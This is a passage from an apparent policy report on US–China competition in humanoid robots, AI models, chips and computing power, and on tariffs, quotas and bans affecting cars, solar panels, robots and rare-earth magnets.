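
Chinese firms have some substitutes. XPeng's Iron humanoid uses the Turing chip that the company designed for its cars, and D-Robotics, a spin-off from the car-chip designer Horizon Robotics, sells computers for robots. For simulation, developers can use Google's MuJoCo, which is free and open source, or a Chinese product such as Motphys.

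If the supply of Jetson modules stopped, robots already in use would keep working, but makers would have to redesign new ones around a different computer and retest software tuned for Nvidia's. A weaker computer might also force them to use a smaller control model. Xiaomi's household tests give a rough idea of how much that would lower the success rate. The version with 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) succeeded 61% of the time, the 5.1-billion version 75% and the 10.5-billion version 79%. The 14-point difference between the smallest and middle versions is roughly what two doublings of training data would add.

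Chinese factories could probably make enough replacement chips, because humanoid makers need only tens of thousands a year and SMIC already makes 7-nanometre processors for phones. A cut-off would therefore be more likely to delay the industry than stop it. Losing Isaac would matter less than losing the Nvidia graphics chips it runs on, which developers also use to train their models.

### Cheap robots or better models?

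MERICS describes how China's ability to make robots cheaply and in large numbers could spread them through its factories and give Chinese firms control of the market, even if their software is behind at first. Electric cars followed a similar path. Deploying robots has a further benefit, because they also produce training data as they work. Ten thousand robots working eight hours a day for 300 days would record 24 million hours a year. The online retailer JD.com, which has one of the largest collection plans in China, hopes to collect 10 million hours in two years.

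But most of those hours would show the same few movements, and repeated recordings of a robot moving the same crate add little. The robots also have to be useful enough to sell first, and few of today's humanoids go to factories or warehouses.

Xiaomi's method further weakens the link between robot sales and data. Its 100,000 hours of basic training data came from people using handheld grippers, and it then needed only about 7,000 hours from its own robots. China may still have an advantage in collecting data, but mainly because of lower wages. One company head told Peng that lower wages make real-world data cheaper to obtain in China than in the United States.

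The opposing argument is that robot bodies are becoming alike, so the best control model will decide who leads. EngineAI's founder, Zhao Tongyang, told Yicai Global that a humanoid able to run once cost several million yuan to make and now costs about 100,000. Component orders that used to cover a few dozen custom units can now equip 1,000 robots of a standard design. Wang He, the founder of Galbot, expects control models to play a key role in whether humanoids become useful products. His company develops such models, so he has an interest in that view, but it is supported by how slowly humanoids work in factories.

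However, the best model may not bring lasting profits. Physical Intelligence lets anyone download π0.5, and Xiaomi has promised to release its model too. If a robot maker can get a model nearly as good for free, it won't pay much for the best one. Profits would then go to firms with reliable machines, loyal customers or parts that others can't make, such as high-end ball screws.

The model-first argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of what limits robots today than as a forecast of who will profit later. The hardware argument could still prove right once a control model is good enough for thousands of robots to do varied paid work, because the robots sold would then generate useful data.

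A general AI company could also overtake both groups. DoNews's *The Robot Data Business* (2026) quotes Huang Darong, an entrepreneur who sells robot training data. He estimates that OpenAI has gathered about 10 million hours of raw recordings, and says Chinese robot firms buy few because they lack money. That explanation is doubtful given how much these firms have raised. Wang Qian of the Chinese firm X Square Robot thinks a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to displace specialised ones for now. If one did, Chinese robot makers could come to depend on a foreign supplier for their control models, as COMAC does for its aircraft engines.

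## AI models and computing power: state support against private spending

Chinese robot makers will depend less on foreign control models if China's own general AI models keep up. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. It was about three months behind the best publicly available American model. Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less computing power than their American rivals, and American technology companies spend much more on AI than the Chinese state does.

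### What the Chinese state pays for

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces money from 1,863 government guidance funds through up to four layers of intermediate funds to the firms that received it. It finds that the guidance funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

Much of that money probably did not go to developers of AI models. The economists identified AI firms by searching business registrations for keywords that included "big data", "automation" and "robotics", so a company that automates packaging lines could qualify. The search matched 1.4 million Chinese firms. AI firms received 23% of the money that government funds invested, only slightly more than their 21% share of private venture funds' investment.

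Government funds chose less proven firms. At the time of investment, the average privately backed AI firm had produced about three times as much software as the average government-backed one. By the end of 2023, software output at the government-backed firms had grown by around 500%, faster than at the privately backed ones. Because the government-backed firms started with less software, their faster percentage growth doesn't necessarily mean they added more products, and the privately backed firms still had more software in total. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study, says it is unclear whether the results justify the money.

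Private investors often followed the state. Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private venture money, 71% received government money first. Private funds were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money came through another fund. They may have taken the choice as a sign of the firm's quality or of its useful political connections. The other 5,508 government-backed firms, more than half of the total, had attracted no private venture money by 2023.

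The state also buys about $5.6 billion of AI a year. Earlier work by some of the same economists found that government purchases of facial recognition software stimulated innovation.

Cities also subsidise computing with vouchers that pay part of a firm's bill for renting AI chips in a data centre. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for them in July 2025. The vouchers help small firms that cannot afford their own chips, but they do not increase the number of chips in the country.

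The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. This is a local content rule, like the battery whitelist, but it is worth much less to the buyer. Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of computing equipment. If power costs 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, running that equipment all year costs about $85 million. Spread over five years, the cost of the site is another $1.3 billion a year. Halving the power price would lower the total annual cost by only about 3%.

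In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the AI Plus programme, which is meant to increase the use of AI. The guidelines set adoption targets for AI devices and software agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields that include research, industry and public services. Wide adoption would bring Chinese developers revenue and show them where their models fail. But adoption is hard to measure, and officials trying to meet a target may buy software that nobody needs, just as a quota can lead to purchases of robots that do no useful work.

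### American companies spend more

Large American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that China's industry ministry has a 2030 target for AI computing, with $532 billion of investment planned over five years. Some of that investment will presumably come from private firms.

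| | Total ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government funds' investment in AI firms, 2000–2023 | 184 | 8 |
| Planned Chinese investment in AI computing over five years | 532 | 106 |
| Large American firms' spending on AI infrastructure, 2025 | 420 | 420 |

The Chinese funds invested more in later years than in earlier ones. But even if they had invested all $184 billion after 2014, the average would have been only about $20 billion a year.

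Private investors have also accepted very large losses. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That quarterly loss exceeds the $8.2 billion with which China launched its national AI fund in 2025, and is more than twice the combined loss of the 22 core Chinese solar companies over nine months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company is still raising money, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

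This weakens a standard argument for state funding, that private investors will not wait long enough. They will wait if they expect a large enough market and can see sales growing. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier, and its gross margin was 39%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Its sales therefore more than covered their direct costs, and its losses came from other spending, such as research and staff. Its rival Anthropic had an operating loss of only $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, which makes eventual profits more plausible. A solar maker that sells panels below production cost cannot offer investors the same prospect.

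Private investors also lose patience more easily than governments do. If OpenAI's growth stalled, its investors could refuse to fund the next round, whereas Chinese city governments often keep supporting failing firms to protect jobs and their own stakes.

Private venture money is scarcer in China, but the state did not create every leading developer there. DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early work.

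The American government has also become an investor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts 30 announced investments, worth $26.7 billion across all industries, since Donald Trump returned to office. Private companies spend far more than that on AI alone.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, the gap had grown to 93 days.

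Measured this way, the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so a single reading depends heavily on its date. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests, intentionally or not, so the three-month figure probably understates the gap.

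American companies may also have stronger models that they have not released. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the technology analyst Dan Wang estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Even that lead is short compared with the one in chipmaking, where the leading Chinese firm is several generations behind.

### Distillation and the spread of knowledge

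One explanation for the short gap is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can save a lot of trial and error, because the answers already contain worked solutions.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people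 familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

The timing somewhat supports the second view. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. That is very little time to question a new model on a large scale, train on the answers and test the result. Moonshot could have learned from earlier American models, but it probably needed considerable skill of its own to match the newer one.

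Distillation also works only on models that a developer can query. If American companies kept their best models for internal use, Chinese developers could not distill them, though they could still read published research and hire people who had worked in American laboratories.

Knowledge of how to build AI models seems to spread quickly between firms, as it did in solar but not in batteries. Chinese developers get part of the benefit of American research spending, much as Chinese panel makers benefited from European solar subsidies. Unlike the European governments, which chose to pay for those panels, OpenAI's investors did not choose to help Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

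### The shortage of chips

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap between models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's capacity is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Colossus 2 would then have the equivalent of more than a million.

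Wang puts the overall American advantage in AI computing at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Yet China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds against 56 in the United States, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. China therefore has over 40% of the American capacity in buildings and power supply, but only 11–14% of the AI computing. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, say China's rapid construction of power plants could help it close the gap. Extra electricity will do little to close it, though, until China has more advanced chips to use that power.

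Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. Huawei's main limit until about 2028 is high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of this memory to shrink by a factor of almost seven between 2026 and 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost threefold to ninefold, which would cancel about half of Huawei's gain.

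Chinese firms have worked around the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. According to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian site ServerNews, the foreign capacity that China uses remotely is equivalent to a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger.

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access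 to such chips entirely.

Such a delay would widen the model gap even if each new release were as strong as before. If Moonshot were two months behind on the day of each release and released a model every six months, the gap would grow to eight months before the next release and average five. With a release every twelve months, it would grow to fourteen and average eight. The effect depends on how many licences the American government grants, and Moonshot can narrow the gap with smaller updates between major releases.

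DeepSeek has gone further in replacing Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial customer traffic for the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model. Running a finished model on Huawei's chips is easier than training one on them. A small group of chips can run one copy of a finished model, but training a large model requires tens of thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and one fault can hold up the rest. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is accurate, Chinese hardware can already train large models, though perhaps not as quickly or cheaply as Nvidia's.

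DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that two of these chips have about as much computing power as one H100. The new site would therefore have about the same capacity as Horinger has today, equal to another 7% of Colossus 2's.

Critics argue that export controls give Huawei a protected market, as the whitelist did for CATL. Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. But CATL could expand as soon as orders arrived, while Huawei's output depends on how much memory it can get, so extra demand will do little to speed up its learning until the memory shortage eases. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself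 until 2028 or 2029. For at least the next two years, the controls probably hurt Chinese developers more than a stronger Huawei helps them.

### Are open-weight models like cheap solar panels?

Chinese AI models have already affected American prices. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI cut the price of two of its latest models after business customers moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese ones. Chinese solar panels put foreign manufacturers under similar price pressure.

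However, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is not especially cheap. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI can therefore match the Chinese price, which most foreign solar-panel makers could not do.

A solar firm has to manufacture every panel it sells, whereas an AI developer pays once to create a model and can then copy it for almost nothing, though each answer still takes computing power. A hypothetical model might cost $500 million to develop and $2 per million tokens to run.

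| Tokens sold (trillion) | Development cost per million tokens | Running cost per million tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10.00 | $2 | $12.00 |
| 500 | $1.00 | $2 | $3.00 |
| 5,000 | $0.10 | $2 | $2.10 |

A closed developer with many customers has a large advantage over one with few, because it spreads the development cost over more customers. Releasing the weights gives up most of that advantage, because any company with enough chips can download the model and sell access to it while paying only the $2. The original developer then cannot charge much more than $2 unless it offers a better service or its competitors run short of chips.

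Moonshot still had good reason to release its weights. In July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Open weights let companies with spare chips serve customers whom Moonshot would have had to turn away. This spreads the model, but Moonshot earns less than it would by serving those customers itself.

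Chinese solar firms borrowed much of the science and built most of the factories. China's AI developers have competitive models, but the United States has most of the data centres that run such models, so a cheap Chinese model could bring a good deal of business to American cloud companies.

AI customers can also switch suppliers more easily than the carmakers that bought CATL's batteries could. Willison tried Kimi with a command that works with any service using OpenAI's standard format. A business whose software uses that format can switch models by changing the web address, access key and model name, although it should test the new model first. A Chinese developer that won customers by selling at a loss could therefore lose them as soon as a rival offered a lower price.

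Closed developers may have a form of learning by doing that open ones lack. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could train models directly on feedback from users. A developer whose model runs on other companies' computers does not see most of that feedback. According to the same article, open models should do well in repetitive automation, where price matters more than the highest ability, and their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability.

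Production subsidies of the kind that helped solar firms would therefore do less for AI models. Public money could do more by paying for computing power and research, but the supply of chips limits computing power, and computing power alone is not enough. Amazon has far more of it than Moonshot, yet on 3 December its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi. Research skill accounts for much of the difference, and the chip shortage also makes it harder for China to keep skilled researchers. Wang notes that many move to American laboratories, partly for higher pay and partly for more computing power.

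## Foreign tariffs, bans and dependence on Chinese parts

In 2007 Chinese firms made 67 times as many solar panels as buyers in China installed. Chinese carmakers rely less on foreign buyers, but exports still made up about 35% of the industry's sales in 2026. Both industries also used exports to sell surplus output.

Exports also add to a maker's production experience. The learning formula can be used to calculate how much higher a maker's unit cost would be today if foreign governments had shut it out from the start and its home sales had stayed the same.

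| Share of output exported | Extra cost at a 9.2% learning rate | Extra cost at a 20% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 35% (cars in 2026) | 6% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 98.5% (solar in 2007) | 80% | 287% |

Few solar firms could have survived costs two to four times as high, but carmakers probably could have withstood their own higher costs because they had a huge market at home.

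### What is in force and what is proposed

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU duties on battery-electric cars made in China | In force since October 2024, for five years |
| EU quotas on hybrid cars from all countries | In force since 1 December 2026, for at most 200 days |
| US 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars | In force since September 2024 |
| US ban on Chinese software and hardware in connected cars | Software from model year 2027, hardware from 2030 |
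| US price floors and tariffs on solar products | Signed in August 2026, to start on 4 December |
| US ban on new models of foreign-made mobile robots | In force since 28 July 2026 |
| US bill to stop the military using Chinese robots | Proposal, passed by the House of Representatives in July 2026 |
| Wider EU trade defences | In preparation, according to Euronews' *EU quotas on hybrid cars come into force following China trade deal* (2026) |

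### Cars: from electric to hybrid, and from duties to quotas

The EU set a different duty for each carmaker, on top of its ordinary 10% car tariff. Argus Media's *EU accepts VW's price commitment on China BEV imports* (2026) lists additional duties of 17% for BYD, 18.8% for Geely, 35.3% for state-owned SAIC and 7.8% for Tesla's Chinese-made cars.

The duties cover only battery-electric cars, so Chinese firms exported more hybrids to the EU. EU imports of hybrids from China rose from 107,000 in 2024 to 302,000 in 2025, according to Eurostat figures cited in Ma and Tao's *China, EU hybrid auto trade deal secures export growth, fair treatment* (2026). MERICS finds that Chinese electric-vehicle brands doubled their share of the EU market in a year, partly by quadrupling exports of plug-in hybrids. Sales of Chinese battery-electric cars fell for a while, but AsiaOne's *China, EU strike deal to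 halve Chinese hybrid exports* (2026) reports that exports of these cars were rising again by October 2026 despite the duties. The duties seem to have changed which cars Chinese firms sold in Europe more than how many, though sales might have grown faster without them.

European governments then turned to hybrids. Volkswagen was cutting 100,000 jobs, and China's trade surplus with the EU had reached €360.6 billion in 2025 (Blenkinsop, *EU wants initial Chinese action on trade gap by early October*, 2026). On 9 October, the EU and China agreed to restrain China's hybrid exports. The resulting quotas cover hybrids from every country, and no imports are allowed above them (EUbusiness, *Commission imposes provisional import quotas on hybrid cars*, 2026).

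The EU's trade commissioner said the deal could cut China's hybrid exports to the bloc to less than half the level they would otherwise have reached. China's quota is 192,000 cars for 200 days, or about 350,000 a year, which is 16% more than the EU imported from China in 2025. Together, these figures imply that officials expected more than 700,000 cars a year without the deal.

China did well in these talks. A Chinese trade official told the state-run Global Times that the EU's usual method, based on average imports in 2022–2024, would have given China only 70,000 cars a year and Japan 257,000. *China clinches top hybrid car export quota under EU’s provisional measures* (Li, 2026) also reports that Japan, Britain, South Korea and Turkey complained at the World Trade Organization. They face quotas too, because of a surge in imports that came mainly from China.

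A limit on the number of cars exported gives carmakers a reason to earn more from each one. When Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States in 1981, its carmakers sent more expensive models and built factories there. Chinese industry bodies now recommend much the same for Europe.

A carmaker can also avoid the EU duty by promising not to sell below an agreed price. If an electric car arrives at €25,000, a 20.7% duty raises its cost to about €30,200, and the EU collects the extra €5,200. With a minimum price of €30,200, the buyer pays the same but the exporter keeps the €5,200. The exporter could use that money to discount its hybrids, a risk the law firm CMS calls cross-compensation. In February 2026 the EU accepted a minimum price for one model that Volkswagen builds in Anhui, along with a limit on volume and a promise to invest in the EU. Talks about minimum prices for other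 carmakers continue.

The United States has closed its market much more completely. Its connected-vehicle rule also covers cars that Chinese-controlled firms build in the country, so they cannot avoid it by building a local factory. But Chinese brands had sold almost no cars there, so they lost a possible future market and very little existing business. They expanded elsewhere, including in Britain, which has not copied the EU duties and accounts for 30% of Chinese new-car sales in Western Europe. China's total car exports kept growing fast.

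Some production has moved to Europe. Gasgoo's *Chinese EVs Skip Tariffs and Bet on Price Guarantees in Europe* lists Chery's plant in Spain, BYD's planned plant in Hungary and a CATL battery factory, also in Hungary. MERICS describes the shift as more modest, saying that XPeng licenses production to a plant in Austria and that several projects add little to what Chinese firms already had.

### Solar: a minimum price at four stages

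The EU also set minimum prices for Chinese solar panels from 2013 to 2018. SolarWorld, the German manufacturer that had led the campaign for protection, still went bankrupt in 2017.

The United States is now trying broader restrictions, with new tariffs and minimum import prices on polysilicon. These replace solar tariffs that expired in February 2026, as Hunton's *US imposes new tariffs and minimum import prices on polysilicon* (2026) explains. The US share of the world's polysilicon production capacity fell from 50% in 2005 to under 2% in 2024, according to White House figures in Xinhua's *Trump signs executive order to impose 15 pct tariff on polysilicon products* (2026). S&P Global puts China's share at 95% in 2025.

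Shanghai Metals Market's *US Finalizes Section 232 Measures on Polysilicon* (2026) lists the four US price floors: $21 per kilogram for polysilicon, $100 per kilogram for ingots and wafers, $0.22 per watt for cells and $0.38 per watt for modules. Wafers, cells and modules from most countries also face a 15% tariff. The floors matter more than the tariff. Polysilicon cost about $6 per kilogram in China in mid-November, so a 15% tariff would have added less than a dollar, while the floor more than triples the price. Earlier duties on Chinese panels led firms to assemble them in other Asian countries, but a floor that applies to imports from every country removes the price advantage of doing so.

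This protection will raise panel prices for American solar developers. In *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives* (2026), the White House justifies it on security grounds, arguing that the country cannot make enough semiconductors without a reliable domestic supply of polysilicon. But chips need far less polysilicon than solar panels do, so a price floor on all solar products is an expensive way to secure the supply for chips. In *Polysilicon and the Merits of Trade Measures as Industrial Policy*, Cai (2026) doubts that trade measures will rebuild American capacity without domestic incentives and a coordinated market outside China, and SolarWorld's failure supports that view.

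### Robots: a ban before the market exists

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) stopped authorising new models of foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", including humanoids and four-legged robots. Its notice cites a finding by security agencies that such robots could collect data on Americans and that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots".

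Humanoid robots pose a real security risk because they carry cameras and microphones through homes and factories and can move objects. In September 2025 security researchers showed that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of several Unitree models. A maker can fix such a flaw, but it can also change a robot's behaviour through a software update after sale, so testing before sale cannot rule out misuse.

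However, the ban is poorly suited to this danger. A separate FCC (2026) fact sheet says that shops may keep selling models already authorised, owners may keep using theirs, and federal agencies may still buy foreign robots. If Unitree's cameras are a threat, so are the ones on older models. The ban also covers robots from Germany, Japan and South Korea. It makes more sense as protection for American manufacturers, which also appears in the finding as supply-chain risk.

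The House bill would close one of these gaps by barring the military from using Chinese robots, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026). To become law, it also needs the Senate's approval and normally the president's signature. The US could also impose tariffs on robots. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery under the same law it used for polysilicon.

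The ban could also cover robots from American firms. *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* (Allen, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a robot counts as foreign unless it is built in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its component cost. Suppose an American firm spends $40,000 on parts for each robot, half on American parts and half on Chinese ones. If American parts cost twice as much as Chinese ones, the firm would have to replace about $4,500 of the Chinese parts to pass the 65% threshold, which would raise its total parts bill by about 11%. The firm could instead ask the Pentagon for an exemption, but it would have to disclose its suppliers and present a plan to make more in the United States. The Pentagon had granted no exemptions for robots by August.

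Fixed industrial arms are mostly exempt, and firms may import small batches of prototypes for testing.

European politicians have argued more about cars than robots, though the chair of the European Parliament's trade committee wants to extend the hybrid deal to other sectors. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, will set security requirements for connected products from any country. These requirements should help with careless flaws like Unitree's, but less so if a government orders a manufacturer to misuse its own updates.

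### Magnets, motors and export licences

Foreign robot makers also depend on China for magnets. The strongest magnets, which contain the rare-earth metal neodymium, let a small motor produce enough force to move a robot's arm. Many also contain dysprosium or terbium, which help them keep their strength when hot. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets.

Since April 2025, China has required licences to export several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford stopped a Chicago plant for a week that May because it was short of magnets. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the controls had affected work on the Optimus humanoid and that China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use. In the October 2026 deal with the EU, China agreed to keep speeding up approvals through a "green channel". Exporters still need licences, so Beijing could slow approvals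 again in a later dispute.

Robot makers need few magnets so far. If a humanoid contains 3 kilograms, 10,000 humanoids need 30 tonnes, while plants outside China make well over 10,000 tonnes a year. Even if the price rose from $100 to $300 per kilogram, each robot would cost only $600 more. Robot makers could therefore outbid most other buyers, if they could find magnets of the right kind. Some foreign magnet plants also use Chinese dysprosium and terbium, so a complete cut-off of Chinese supplies would affect them too.

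Losing Chinese motors, gears and other parts would do more damage. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's Optimus robot would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. A factory that pays a worker $60,000 a year and wants to recover its investment within two years can spend at most $120,000 on a robot that replaces that worker. Without Chinese suppliers, the parts alone would exceed that limit.

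China would lose little revenue at first if it withheld parts from American humanoid makers. Three of the main ones shipped at most 1,500 humanoids between them in 2025, and even at $30,000 of Chinese parts per robot, sales would total only $45 million. Retaliation could hurt China much more, because its humanoids rely on Nvidia's onboard computers and on German and Japanese ball screws, which would be harder to replace.

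Cutting off exports also weakens China's future threats to do so, because other governments respond by funding alternative suppliers. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan's government helped finance the Australian producer Lynas. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Buying shares in a mining company and guaranteeing its sales is much of what Chinese governments did for solar and car firms. A cut-off would hurt most in the next few years, before such projects produce in volume.

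### Subsidies, shared markets or Chinese factories

Subsidies for domestic makers directly address the lack of suppliers, and the magnet deal shows that subsidies can target a single weak point. They carry the same risks as China's subsidies, such as support that continues after it has served its purpose. A subsidised American motor maker would also need customers, and American humanoid makers do not yet buy many motors.

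Countries could solve part of that problem by sharing a market. The US polysilicon measures are a step towards this, since the commerce secretary may ease them for partners that adopt a similar minimum price, according to projectfinance.law's *Polysilicon Tariffs* (2026). Joint purchasing of magnets or robots would go further. Suppose the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea have markets of equal size. If each buys only from its own maker, each maker gets a quarter of the experience that a single shared supplier would have, and its costs are 21% higher at a 9.2% learning rate or 56% higher at 20%. The American robot ban encourages this division because it applies to German robots as well as Chinese ones.

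The third option is to admit Chinese factories on conditions, as China did with foreign carmakers. Shanghai's deal with Tesla brought in a competitor that forced local firms to improve. Europe could require Chinese robot makers to train local engineers, buy local parts and keep data on European servers. But China's experience with Volkswagen suggests that local partners who earn easy profits may learn little. A local factory also doesn't resolve security concerns if engineers in China still write the software. This option therefore suits batteries and motors better than complete robots.

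### Would an early ban slow Chinese robot makers?

Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, says the US ban on foreign-made humanoid robots removes an important future market but will not materially slow China's overall development of humanoids (Chan 2026, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*). The learning formula supports this for now. If the United States would have bought a tenth of Chinese humanoids, losing those sales would leave makers' costs only 1–3% higher than they would otherwise be.

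But robot makers can rely less on domestic demand than carmakers could. Chinese drivers bought millions of electric cars, whereas much of the demand for humanoids comes from state-backed centres and performances. Useful robots will pay for themselves first where wages are high, so if rich countries close their markets early, Chinese robot makers will lose the customers most likely to pay full price and the experience of working in those customers' factories.

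That loss would be serious only if Europe, Japan and South Korea also shut out Chinese robots. Europe's handling of cars suggests that it would rather negotiate quotas. An American ban alone would probably hurt American users more than Chinese makers at first. University laboratories and start-ups use cheap Chinese robots to develop their own software, and Nvidia based a humanoid design unveiled in June 2026 on a Unitree body. American users can keep buying already authorised models, but these will fall further behind as Chinese makers release new ones.
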